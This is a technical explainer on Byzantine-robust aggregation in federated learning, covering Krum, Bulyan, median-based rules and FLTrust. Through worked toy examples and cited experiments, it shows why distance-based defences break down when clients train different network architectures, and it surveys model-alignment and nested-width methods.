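# Why parameter-space Byzantine defences break down when federated clients train different model architectures

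## Federated learning, Byzantine clients and the rules that compare parameter vectors

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own private data and sends the resulting parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, to a central server. The server combines the parameters into one model and sends it back to the clients. Researchers at Google introduced the method with phones in mind, because people's messages and photographs are useful for training but private. Hospitals have since used it to train models on medical images they are not allowed to pool.

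The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot directly check that a client trained on them honestly. A faulty or hostile client can send any numbers. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. Since 2017 researchers have proposed many ways of combining contributions so that a minority of Byzantine clients cannot ruin the result. The best-known methods treat each client's parameters as a point in space and find where most of the points lie. The points must all lie in the same space, which in practice means that all clients must train networks with the same architecture (the same kind, number, order and size of layers), although many would prefer not to.

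### One round of averaging, and how one client can take it over

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out as follows. At the start of round $t$ the server holds a vector $w_t$ of $d$ parameters. It picks some clients at random and sends them $w_t$. Each of them runs stochastic gradient descent (many small steps, each lowering the error on a handful of examples) over its own data and returns its new parameters $w^i$. The server then averages the $n$ vectors it gets back, giving more weight to clients with more data:

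$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i w^i,\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{m_i}{m_1+\dots+m_n},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of examples that client $i$ holds. Some systems send the change $w^i-w_t$ in place of $w^i$. The word "update" covers both, and since every client in a round starts from the same $w_t$, the arithmetic below holds for either. McMahan and colleagues put corrupted updates outside the scope of their work, and in each of their federations all clients trained one architecture.

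A single Byzantine client is enough to defeat the average. Suppose client $n$ wants the server to end up with some vector $U$ of its own choosing. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, pointed out that it need only send

$$w^n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Bigl(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i w^i\Bigr).$$

When the server averages this vector with the honest ones, the honest terms cancel, leaving exactly $U$. The same holds for any linear combination with non-zero weights, so reweighting the clients does not help unless the server knows whose weight to set to zero. With equal weights, the false vector is $nU$ minus the sum of the honest ones. It gets longer as the federation grows, but averaging puts no limit on length. A client that cannot see the other updates will not make the average exactly $U$, but it can still move the average any distance by sending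 a long enough vector.

Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, the fraction of Byzantine contributors at which a rule's guarantee ends. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) notes that the mean of $n$ updates has a breakdown point of $1/n$, so one bad client is enough to end the guarantee.

### What the attackers can do

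The usual threat model has $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine, with $f<n/2$. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine clients can coordinate and that they know the server's rule and every honest vector. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assume much the same. The model is deliberately pessimistic. Someone who has taken over a few thousand phones would not normally see what the other phones send, but a guarantee that holds against an all-knowing attacker also holds against one who knows less.

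Some papers assume a weaker adversary. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) allows corrupted clients to send arbitrary parameters but requires them to follow the cryptographic protocol that adds the updates together. Even the stronger threat model usually requires clients to submit vectors of the correct dimension, a restriction so natural that few papers mention it. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) states it explicitly and lets Byzantine clients behave arbitrarily otherwise.

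Honest clients must also be a majority of those the server samples in each round, which a majority in the whole federation does not guarantee. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, consider the extreme case where the server samples one client per round. Training then succeeds only if every sampled client is honest, which over $T$ rounds has probability $(1-f/n)^T$ when $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine. If a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, the probability over 100 rounds is about 1 in 38,000. They derive a minimum sample size that, with high probability, keeps the number of sampled Byzantine clients within the tolerated limit in every round.

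### Five rules for finding the honest centre

A robust aggregation rule replaces the mean with something that stays near the honest average when some inputs are false. The simplest rules work on one parameter at a time. Write $x^i_k$ for the $k$-th entry of client $i$'s vector. The coordinate-wise median, in the definition of Yin and colleagues, is the vector whose $k$-th entry is

$$g_k=\operatorname{median}\{x^1_k,\dots,x^n_k\}.$$

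Their trimmed mean discards the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values at each coordinate and averages the set $U_k$ that remains:

$$g_k=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x\in U_k}x,\qquad 0\le\beta<\tfrac12.$$

The server has to choose $\beta$ at least as large as the Byzantine fraction, because all the false values might fall on the same side.

The geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates,

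$$\hat z=\arg\min_{z}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\lVert z-w^i\rVert,$$

with weights $\alpha_i$ that play the part of $\lambda_i$ above. It matters that the distances are not squared. Squaring them would give back the ordinary mean, in which a remote point pulls harder the further away it is. Without the square every point pulls with a force equal to its weight, however far off it lies, and Byzantine clients holding less than half the total weight cannot drag the result without limit. Pillutla and colleagues compute an approximation from a few rounds of ordinary weighted averaging. Their server therefore never inspects an individual update, and the price is about three times the communication.

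Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, outputs one of the vectors that the clients actually sent. An obvious way to choose would be to take the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two colluding clients can beat that. One sends a vector so remote that it shifts the centre of the whole cloud, and the other sends the shifted centre and wins. Krum closes this gap by ignoring remote vectors when it scores a candidate. The score of client $i$ is

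$$s(i)=\sum_{i\to j}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2,$$

where $V_i$ is the vector that client $i$ sent and $i\to j$ means that $V_j$ is one of the $n-f-2$ vectors nearest to $V_i$. The server keeps the vector with the lowest score. The original proof needs $2f+2<n$. A slightly different version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) counts the $n-f$ nearest vectors, the candidate itself included, and needs only $f<n/2$. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores, although nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, did so.

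Bulyan adds a second stage to Krum. Its inventors, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, observed that a distance summed over very many coordinates can hide one large error: if honest vectors differ slightly everywhere, a false vector can agree with them almost everywhere, be badly wrong in a single place, and still look close. Bulyan first runs Krum repeatedly to select $\theta=n-2f$ vectors. Then, at each coordinate, it averages the $\theta-2f$ selected values that lie nearest to their median:

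$$g_k=\frac{1}{\theta-2f}\sum_{x\in M_k}x,$$

with $M_k$ standing for those values. This requires $n\ge 4f+3$. At that limit just three values per coordinate survive.

| Rule | Condition | Most Byzantine clients tolerated among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | none may be Byzantine | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $f<n/2$ | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | $f\le\beta n$, $\beta<1/2$ | 49 |
| Geometric median (equal weights) | $f<n/2$ | 49 |
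| Krum (original) | $2f+2<n$ | 48 |
| Bulyan | $4f+3\le n$ | 24 |

A toy example shows how these rules differ from the mean. Five clients train a two-parameter model, and one of them, E, is Byzantine. The four honest vectors average to (1.05, 2.05). To make the server adopt (−1, −2), which would roughly reverse the model, E uses the formula above and subtracts the honest sum of (4.2, 8.2) from five times the target. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, Krum sums over the two nearest neighbours.

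| Client | Vector sent | Squared distances to the two nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 2.2) | 0.02, 0.08 | 0.10 |
| B | (1.2, 2.0) | 0.02, 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C | (0.9, 1.9) | 0.08, 0.10 | 0.18 |
| D | (1.1, 2.1) | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.04 |
| E | (−9.2, −18.2) | 506.02, 516.20 | 1022.22 |

The mean is (−1, −2), as E intended. To compute the median, the server sorts the first entries (−9.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and takes the middle one, then does the same with the second entries. The result is (1.0, 2.0), a vector no client sent. Krum returns D's vector, (1.1, 2.1). The median and Krum results are each about 0.07 from the honest average.

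A cleverer E would send a vector close to the others, and Krum might well choose it. Krum's proof covers this case. Every honest vector has $n-f-2$ neighbours and $f+1$ non-neighbours, and since only $f$ clients are Byzantine, at least one of the non-neighbours is honest. Any Byzantine vector among the neighbours is therefore no further away than some honest vector. A Byzantine vector that Krum chooses must also have a score at least as low as every honest vector's. Together these facts limit the chosen vector's distance from the true gradient (the direction of steepest increase in error, which honest updates estimate), and so the damage it can do, to roughly the scale of the distances between honest vectors.

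### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees rest on equal dimension, on honest updates that lie close together, and on an honest majority.

Every definition above assumes that all clients send vectors with $d$ entries. The median at coordinate $k$ needs a $k$-th entry from every client, and $V_i-V_j$ is undefined if the two vectors differ in length. Each entry must also mean the same thing for every client. A common starting point $w_t$ encourages this, but equal length does not ensure it.

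Closeness enters through the size of the error. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule $F$ by its robustness coefficient,

$$\kappa^*(F)=\sup\frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2},$$

where $S$ is a set of $n-f$ honest clients, $\bar x_S$ is their average, and the supremum runs over all possible vectors and all choices of $S$. The numerator is the squared error and the denominator is the variance of the honest vectors. No rule can bring the coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, and no rule has a finite coefficient unless $n>2f$, so the need for an honest majority comes out of the same analysis. For ten clients with three Byzantine ones their bounds place Krum's coefficient between 1.3 and 10.2, and that of MultiKrum (averaging seven vectors) between 3 and 7.8. In the worst case, then, MultiKrum's squared error is at least three times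 the variance among honest clients. All such guarantees are relative: a rule can meet its bound exactly and still return a useless model if the honest models are far apart.

Other analyses run into the same dependence. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest clients draw their data independently from one distribution, and they require $\eta(n,f)\sqrt d\,\sigma<\lVert g\rVert$, where $g$ is the true gradient, $\sqrt d\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest estimate from it, and $\eta$ is a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$. For ten clients and three attackers $\eta$ works out at about 9, so the gradient has to be some nine times as long as the typical honest error, a condition that the factor $\sqrt d$ makes harder to meet in large models and that *Cronus* (2019) sidesteps by combining predictions. For the geometric median, Pillutla and colleagues bound the excess loss by a term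 proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\theta)^2}\,\max_{k\ \text{honest}}\lVert w^k-w^*\rVert^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the best possible parameter vector and $\theta$ here denotes the Byzantine share of the weight. The first factor is about 1.6 when that share is a tenth and 25 when it is four tenths.

### Honest clients that already disagree

Closeness between updates is an unreliable sign of honesty even when every client trains the same architecture. Client datasets are usually non-IID, meaning they come from different distributions. If one person photographs dogs and another photographs food, their honest updates point in different directions. Allouah and colleagues assume a limit $\zeta^2$ on this disagreement, and their error bound contains a term proportional to the Byzantine fraction times $\zeta^2$ that further training cannot remove.

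In the toy example, suppose A and B now hold one kind of data and send (1.0, 2.0) and (1.2, 2.0), while C and D hold another kind and send (3.0, 0.0) and (3.0, 0.2). The honest average is (2.05, 1.05). If E sends (3.1, 0.1), which looks ordinary beside C's and D's vectors, it gets the lowest Krum score, 0.04, and the server adopts E's vector unchanged. The median becomes (3.0, 0.2). E's single vector has moved both results close to C's and D's, so neither reflects the data of A and B.

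*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) measured the effect with ten clients, three of them Byzantine, training one convolutional network of 1.3 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attackers used "A Little Is Enough", which sends the honest mean shifted at each coordinate by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation, so that the false vectors fall within the honest spread. On IID data the median reached 80.57% accuracy and Krum 79.89%. When the clients held very uneven mixtures of classes, these fell to 15.89% and 18.77%, where random guessing gives 10%. Without an attack, the median reached 76.92% on the same uneven data, so the unevenness alone did not cause the collapse. Both rules lost this much accuracy despite a preliminary step, introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, that replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest.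 The rule proposed in *PRODIGY*, which also penalises updates that are suspiciously alike, reached 57.16% on the uneven data under attack, so comparison in parameter space can still work to some extent here. However, these results come from a test with attackers and a single architecture.

Krum can perform poorly even without an attacker. In attack-free runs, again with one architecture and uneven CIFAR-10 data, Tripathi and colleagues recorded an average accuracy over training of 26.8% for Krum and 57.8% for the geometric median. Krum uses only one client's update per round, and an update from a client whose data covers only a few classes contains little information about the others.

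### Clients whose networks differ

So far every client has trained the same network, but clients may have practical reasons to train different ones. In their survey *Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Ye, Fang and colleagues (2023) note that devices differ in storage and computing power, and that some clients want to design their own models to suit their tasks and requirements. A model that suits a hospital's server will not fit on a wristwatch, and limiting every client to a model that fits the watch wastes the server's capacity. A company may also want to keep its network design secret, but sharing raw weights would give away much of the design because the shapes of the weight matrices reveal the sizes of the layers.

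Ye and colleagues divide such federations into partially and completely heterogeneous ones. A finer division is useful for rules that compare parameters, because the comparison fails differently in each case.

Clients may train nested versions of one network that differ in width, the number of units or channels in a layer. A less powerful device trains a narrower version cut out of the full model. For example, a full layer that connects 100 units to 100 units has 10,000 weights, and a half-width version keeps a 50-by-50 block of 2,500. Each of those 2,500 weights has an agreed place in the full matrix, so the server can match it with the same weight from other clients. The narrow client contributes nothing to the other 7,500.

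Clients may instead train variants within a family, such as residual networks (image classifiers built from repeated blocks) with 18 or 34 layers. Some layers then have the same shape in both networks, while others have no counterpart, and the server has to rely on a convention to decide which layers to compare between the two.

Unrelated model families have no such convention. McMahan and colleagues trained a plain two-layer network with 199,210 parameters and a convolutional network with 1,663,370 to recognise the same handwritten digits, each in a separate federation. If clients with both kinds of network had joined a single federation, the server could not have run Krum, which subtracts one client's vector from another's, because the vectors would have had different lengths. The server also could not have treated an unexpected length as a sign of tampering without rejecting honest clients.

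These two digit recognisers still both take an image and return a probability for each of ten digits. Knowledge distillation uses this shared format to train one model to reproduce the predictions of one or more others, whatever their architectures. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed it from earlier work on model compression in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. In their digit experiment, a network with 800 units in each hidden layer made 146 test errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also learned to match the predictions of a larger network, which itself made 67.

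## Two honest networks that compute the same function but look far apart

The simplest way to let Krum handle both digit recognisers would be to make their vectors equally long. The server could append 1,464,160 zeros to the shorter one and subtract as usual. The subtraction would then be well defined, but it would not mean much, because nothing ties coordinate 1,000 of the plain network to coordinate 1,000 of the convolutional one. Beyond coordinate 199,210, the server would be comparing real weights with zeros it had added itself. Litany, Maron and colleagues (2022) write in *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Architectures using Graph HyperNetworks* that combining vectors of different shapes and sizes directly "can be meaningless or not well defined".

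Padding a network with hidden units whose weights are all zero doesn't change what it computes. Zeros can also stand in for a missing gradient. Blanchard and colleagues have their server treat a silent client as if it had sent the zero vector, which means no change to the model. Problems arise when the server measures distances, because the distance between two weight vectors is a poor guide to whether the networks behave alike.

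### Four small networks

Take a network A with one input, two hidden units and one output:

$$f_A(x)=\operatorname{relu}(3x)+\operatorname{relu}(-x),$$

where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A returns 3x for positive x and |x| for negative x. Its incoming weights are (3, −1) and its outgoing weights (1, 1), so a client that trained it would send (3, −1, 1, 1).

The order of the hidden units is arbitrary. A second client may have learned the same two units in the opposite order and send (−1, 3, 1, 1). The function is the same because the output is a sum, yet the squared distance between the two vectors is 4² + 4² = 32. Their mean, (1, 1, 1, 1), returns 2x for positive x and 0 for negative x, so averaging two correct models produces one that is wrong everywhere except at zero.

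A third client trains a wider network, with three hidden units, in which two identical units share the work of A's first one. Each has the incoming weight 3 and half the outgoing weight. The function is again the same. To compare this split copy with A, the server pads A with a zero in each group of weights:

$$\lVert(3,-1,0,\,1,1,0)-(3,3,-1,\,0.5,0.5,1)\rVert^2=0+16+1+0.25+0.25+1=18.5.$$

A Byzantine client copies A but flips the sign of one outgoing weight, sending (3, −1, 1, −1). Its network gives the correct output for positive x but the wrong sign for every negative x. The squared distance between this vector and A is 4.

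| Network | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −2 | Squared distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| A with its units swapped | 6 | 2 | 32 |
| A with its first unit split | 6 | 2 | 18.5 |
| Malicious copy | 6 | −2 | 4 |

Any limit on distance loose enough to admit the split copy also admits the malicious one.

Rescaling can make distances even less informative. Multiplying a relu unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 does not change the output. Rescaling A's first unit this way moves A by about 730 in squared distance. Rescaling the second unit of both A and the malicious copy brings those two networks within 0.04 of each other, although only A is still correct. Training would not normally produce such lopsided units, but there is no limit to how far apart two equivalent networks can be.

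Reordering alone gives a network an enormous number of equivalent forms. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about $10^{3498}$ orderings for a three-layer network of width 512 and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a common image classifier.

Differences in width remain a problem when clients send parameter changes instead of parameters. The narrow client's update is padded with zeros, which represent "no change", so its distance from a wide client's update includes everything the wide client learned in weights that the narrow client lacks.

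### Krum with two families

Suppose ten clients take part, five with two hidden units and five with three, and the server runs Krum with f = 2. This satisfies Krum's condition, since 2f + 2 = 6 is less than 10. To make Krum's task as easy as possible, assume honest clients within a family agree exactly, so every honest narrow client sends A and every honest wide client sends the split copy.

Krum sums the distances to the n − f − 2 = 6 nearest vectors, but a client has only four peers in its own family, so at least two of the six must come from outside it. If all ten clients are honest, every score is 2 × 18.5 = 37, all of it from the gap between the families. Real clients would also differ a little within each family, and those small differences would determine which vector Krum selects.

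Now suppose one client in each family is Byzantine. Both send the malicious copy, and the wide client adds a third unit with zero weights. An honest narrow client then has three peers at distance 0, two Byzantine vectors at 4 and one wide client at 18.5, for a score of 26.5. This is the lowest score, so Krum returns an honest network. But the Byzantine clients score 36.5, better than the honest wide clients' 55.5. MultiKrum, which averages the eight best vectors, would therefore include both malicious copies and leave out two honest vectors.

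The attackers can do better by choosing weights between the families. Suppose both send a network with incoming weights (3, 1) and outgoing weights (1, 1), again with a zero unit added to the wide version. This network returns 4x for positive x and 0 for negative x, so it is wrong everywhere except at zero. Its squared distance is 4 from A and 6.5 from the split copy.

| Sender | Score when the attackers send malicious copies | Score when they aim between the families |
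|---|---|---|
| Each of four honest narrow clients | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Each of four honest wide clients | 55.5 | 31.5 |
| Each of two Byzantine clients | 36.5 | **22.5** |

This time Krum selects the false network, which is possible only because the families are far apart. If all ten clients had trained A, each of the eight honest ones would have had at least six neighbours at distance 0, and an attacker could have matched their score only by sending A itself.

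Krum has not failed by its own standard, since robust aggregation aims at the honest average. The false vector lies at a squared distance of 0.625 from that average, while every honest vector lies at 4.625. However, even a rule that found the honest average exactly would produce a poor model, because the average of A and the split copy outputs 3x for positive x, as it should, but only a quarter of |x| for negative x.

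If the server ran Krum separately within each family, a family of five clients could tolerate only one Byzantine client, because Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, and the two Byzantine clients could join the same family. The families would also learn nothing from each other, which defeats much of the purpose of having them in one federation.

Uneven data can also push honest updates apart, and Li and colleagues found that some aggregation schemes then fail even with no Byzantine client present. More similar data would bring such updates closer together, but it would not help the narrow and wide clients above, which already compute the same function. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, likewise describe detectors based on distance or clustering in parameter space as brittle when architectures vary and prone to flagging honest clients. They also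 tested padded versions of such rules against attackers, and the results appear below with the account of their own method, Horus.

### Norm limits and a reference update

Some defences do not measure distances between clients. The simplest limits the length, or norm, of each update so that no client can move the average far by sending huge numbers. A server can compute the norm of a vector with any number of entries, but a suitable limit depends on the architecture. A and the malicious copy each have a squared norm of 12, while the split copy has 20.5. A limit of 15 on the squared norm would therefore cut back the honest wide client's update and let the malicious one through. The server could set a separate limit for each architecture, but it would need to know the normal length for each, and some architectures may have only one client to estimate it from.

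*FLTrust* (2020) adds a check on direction. The server collects a small clean dataset of its own, for instance 100 examples, and in every round trains the current global model on it just as a client would. This gives a reference update $g_0$. The server scores each client's update $g_i$ by the cosine of its angle to $g_0$, sets negative scores to zero, rescales every update to the length of $g_0$, and averages:

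$$TS_i=\max\!\left(0,\frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right),\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i.$$

A very long update has no extra influence, and one that points away from the reference gets no weight. The server does not need to know how many clients are malicious. The method was designed for and tested against attackers in federations where all clients and the server train the same global model.

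The trust score depends on that shared model because the inner product $\langle g_i,g_0\rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so it needs equal lengths and matching coordinates, just as subtraction does. If we treat the toy vectors as updates and use A as the reference, the malicious copy gets a trust score of 0.83. The honest split copy gets 0.45 after padding, and the honest swapped copy gets 0 because its cosine is negative. A server that knew all the architectures could train a reference model for each and score every client against the right one. But the final step adds the updates together, which still requires them to have the same shape.

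### What a common starting point can do

The strongest objection to this argument is that the swapped copy is an artificial problem. In ordinary federated learning, all clients start the round from the same vector $w_t$, and a few steps of training are unlikely to make one client's unit 5 play the role of another client's unit 12.

The evidence supports this for a single architecture, in two experiments with only honest clients. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate small datasets and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either parent. *$C^2M^3$* (2024), which presents a method for merging several models at once, includes a small federated test with ten clients training one convolutional network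 on CIFAR-10. The method's search for a better ordering of the units quickly returned the existing one when the clients had a common start. Reordering gave visibly better results than federated averaging when they started from different values, especially after long local training.

Starting points still matter for large pretrained models. *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026) merges models that detect duplicated code. Merging was consistently weaker and less stable when the models had been fine-tuned from different pretrained bases. For two such bases, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, building a model from whole layers scored 0.738, compared with 0.703 for merging the parameters. This test also had no attackers.

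So the swapped copy need not be a problem for a server whose clients share an architecture and a starting point. The split copy can still be one, because a network with two hidden units and one with three cannot start from the same vector. Clients with nested widths come closest to sharing a starting point, because a narrow client can start from its block of the full model's weights, although few clients may train the weights outside that block. A convolutional network and a recurrent one have no common starting point.

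### Reordering the units before comparing

If a common start is missing, the server can try to reconstruct the correspondence. For any layer $\ell$ with weights $W_\ell$ and biases $b_\ell$, and any permutation matrix $P$ (a matrix that only reorders entries), the replacements

$$W_\ell'=PW_\ell,\qquad b_\ell'=Pb_\ell,\qquad W_{\ell+1}'=W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}$$

leave the network's function unchanged. The next layer simply reads the units in their new order. Ainsworth and colleagues look for the reordering $\pi$ of one model, B, that brings it closest to another, A:

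$$\min_\pi\lVert\operatorname{vec}(\Theta_A)-\operatorname{vec}(\pi(\Theta_B))\rVert^2,$$

where $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are the models' weights. This is Krum's distance, measured after the best possible relabelling. For A and its swapped copy it falls from 32 to 0.

Finding the best reordering exactly is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, so no efficient method is known. Ainsworth and colleagues improve the ordering of one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeat until nothing changes. Their method takes seconds to minutes and uses no data, so a server that has none can run it.

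They tested the result by moving in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and recording how far the loss rose. This rise is called the loss barrier, and when it is near zero, averages of the two models work well. After matching, the barrier disappeared for large, wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, and it fell by 67% on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. It persisted for networks of ordinary width, and they could not remove it early in training. Both exceptions are a problem for federated learning, because many devices can only train thin networks and the server starts combining models in the first round.

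In a test closer to the federated case, Ainsworth and colleagues trained two networks on very different mixtures of the classes in CIFAR-100. The merged model had a lower test loss than either original network, but not a higher accuracy. Each experiment merged honest models with the same architecture.

Krum would also need unit orderings that are consistent across all clients. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that most permutation-based methods align one model to one chosen reference. Ten clients have 45 pairwise distances, and if the server matches each pair separately, the orderings may contradict one another. For example, matching C to B and then B to A can pair different units than matching C to A directly. $C^2M^3$ requires the orderings to be consistent. Aligning every model to one reference would also avoid contradictions, but the server would first have to choose a reference it trusts.

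*Federated Learning with Matched Averaging* (Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) built matching into federated training. In its method, FedMA, the server collects the first layer from every client, matches units that respond to similar features, averages the matched units, and sends the result back. The clients then freeze that layer and train the later ones, and the process repeats one layer at a time. Clients may end up with different numbers of units in a layer. If client $j$ has $L_j$ units, the combined layer has between $\max_j L_j$ and $\sum_j L_j$. FedMA also pads layers, but more carefully, using "dummy" units of zero weight that the server leaves out of the average.

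FedMA beat federated averaging on image and text tasks with uneven data. Its clients were honest and trained the same architecture in each experiment, so its support for unequal layer widths mainly accommodated features that only some clients had learned. When a client's unit doesn't closely match any existing one, FedMA gives it a new position in the combined layer. This preserves rare but useful features, but it would presumably also preserve a feature planted by an attacker, in a position where averaging with honest units could not dilute it.

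Reordering does not solve the problem with the split copy either. If the server puts A's padded zeros in the best position, the squared distance falls from 18.5 to 9.5, but the malicious copy is still closer, at 4.

### Aligning different architectures

To close the remaining gap, a method has to recognise that two units in one network do the work of one unit in another. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allow for this. A relu unit satisfies

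$$\operatorname{relu}(z)=\operatorname{relu}(\alpha z)+\operatorname{relu}((1-\alpha)z),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

so they can divide its incoming weights between two units without changing the function. For the attention heads of a transformer they divide the outgoing side, as the toy example does. They also rotate the vectors that transformers pass from layer to layer, and a rectangular version of the rotation can carry a narrow model into a wider space. Applied to the toy networks, this kind of widening turns A into the split copy exactly. The distance between the honest networks falls to 0 and the malicious copy stays 4 away, which is the ordering a defence needs.

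Trained networks are harder to align. For two image transformers of equal width, independently trained on CIFAR-10, Theus and colleagues measured a loss barrier of 1.69 with plain averaging, 0.36 after matching weights, and 0.00 after a search that also used the training data. When they aligned models of widths 256 and 512, the loss rose noticeably near the smaller model, and they obtained a flat path only by shifting the mixture towards the larger one. A federated server normally lacks the training data that the more successful search needs. The experiments also covered only pairs of honest models.

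Networks of different depths need another method. In *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) divide the deeper network into runs of layers with similar internal features and match each run to one layer of the shallower network. They extend the shallower network with layers that pass their input on unchanged. When widths differ, they merge the most similar units, whichever network these come from, until a chosen number remain. They tested only honest models and report results close to those for merging identical structures. Both models in each pair came from the same family (residual networks, VGG image classifiers or BERT language models). The deeper BERT models were also unusual, because Xu and colleagues made them by repeating layers of the 12-layer originals.

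Work from 2026 reaches further. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transport and Merge*, transfer weights from language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters into models with 1 billion. They run both models on the same inputs and record how strongly each unit in one correlates with each unit in the other. A method called optimal transport turns these correlations into soft correspondences, in which one unit can match a weighted mixture of several. They then change only the units of the small model that respond most strongly. For those units, a layer with weights $W$ gets the new weights

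$$W'=(1-\alpha)\,W+\alpha\sum_m p_m\,R_m V_m S_m,$$

where $V_m$ holds the weights of layer $m$ in the large model. The matrices $R_m$ and $S_m$ translate between the two models' units on the output and input sides, and $p_m$ is larger for layers that correspond better.

The gains were moderate. On humanities questions in Malay, accuracy rose from 42.30% to 46.19%, and to 48.81% after further training. On medical questions, average accuracy barely changed without further training, going from 46.30% to 46.23%. The best values of $\alpha$ were about 0.05 to 0.15, and larger values lowered accuracy in several subjects. Since the correspondence works best when the foreign weights make up about a tenth of the mixture, it is probably too rough to measure distance precisely.

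A similar problem arises in merging graph neural networks, which learn from data such as molecules and social networks. *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls direct averaging "geometrically invalid" and first maps one model's weights into the other's coordinates. It records both models' internal signals $U_A$ and $U_B$ on the same data and finds the matrix $R$ that minimises $\lVert U_AR-U_B\rVert^2$, allowing only rotations, reflections and changes of dimension. When the dimension shrinks, the mapping can lose part of what the wider model learned. *GFFMERGE* (2026) can merge two different types of graph network into a third type by fitting a new network to the old ones' internal representations, so the original models' weights don't need to correspond.

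No one appears to have tested alignment across architectures against an attacker, but there are reasons to think it would be vulnerable. The malicious copy has the same incoming weights as A, so its hidden units respond to every input exactly as A's do. A method that matches units by their responses would pair the two networks' units perfectly and carry over the false outgoing weight. Correlation also ignores scale, so a unit whose signal an attacker has multiplied by 100 would still look like a perfect match. Cui and colleagues list the transfer of biases and unsafe behaviour from the source model among the risks of their method.

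Aligning models by their internal responses also requires the server to have inputs suitable for every model and be able to run the clients' models on them. A server that can do this can examine the outputs directly. Given x = −2, A and both of its honest copies return 2, regardless of their width or the order of their units, while the malicious copy returns −2.

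## Nested widths: when few clients train a parameter

Alignment is unnecessary when the server cuts every client's network out of the same large one, because each weight keeps the same position. But so few clients train some parameters that a small minority of the federation can outvote the honest clients that train them.

### Cutting small models out of a large one

Diao, Tarokh and Ding (2020), in *HeteroFL*, give each client the upper-left corner of every weight matrix. The blocks are nested, so a quarter-width client's weights all lie inside a half-width client's block. After local training the server averages each parameter over the clients that hold it:

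$$w_k=\frac{\sum_i h^i_k\,w^i_k}{\sum_i h^i_k},$$

where $h^i_k$ is 1 if client $i$'s model contains parameter $k$ and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the coverage of parameter $k$. Weights trained at different widths tend to drift to different scales, so narrow clients also multiply their layers' outputs by a constant during training (2 for half width).

The method lets weak devices benefit from strong ones. When every client trained the smallest of five models, one sixteenth of the full width, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.09%. When half the clients trained the full model instead, it rose to 90.29%, close to the 91.99% that Diao and colleagues obtained when every client trained the full model.

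*FjORD* (Horváth, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2021) also uses nested blocks, but a strong client trains several of them. At each local step it picks a random width up to its own maximum and trains only that part of the network. The low-numbered units therefore get the most training, and the network learns to put its most important features there. Horváth and colleagues argue that this ordering aligns hidden units between clients without a search for matches.

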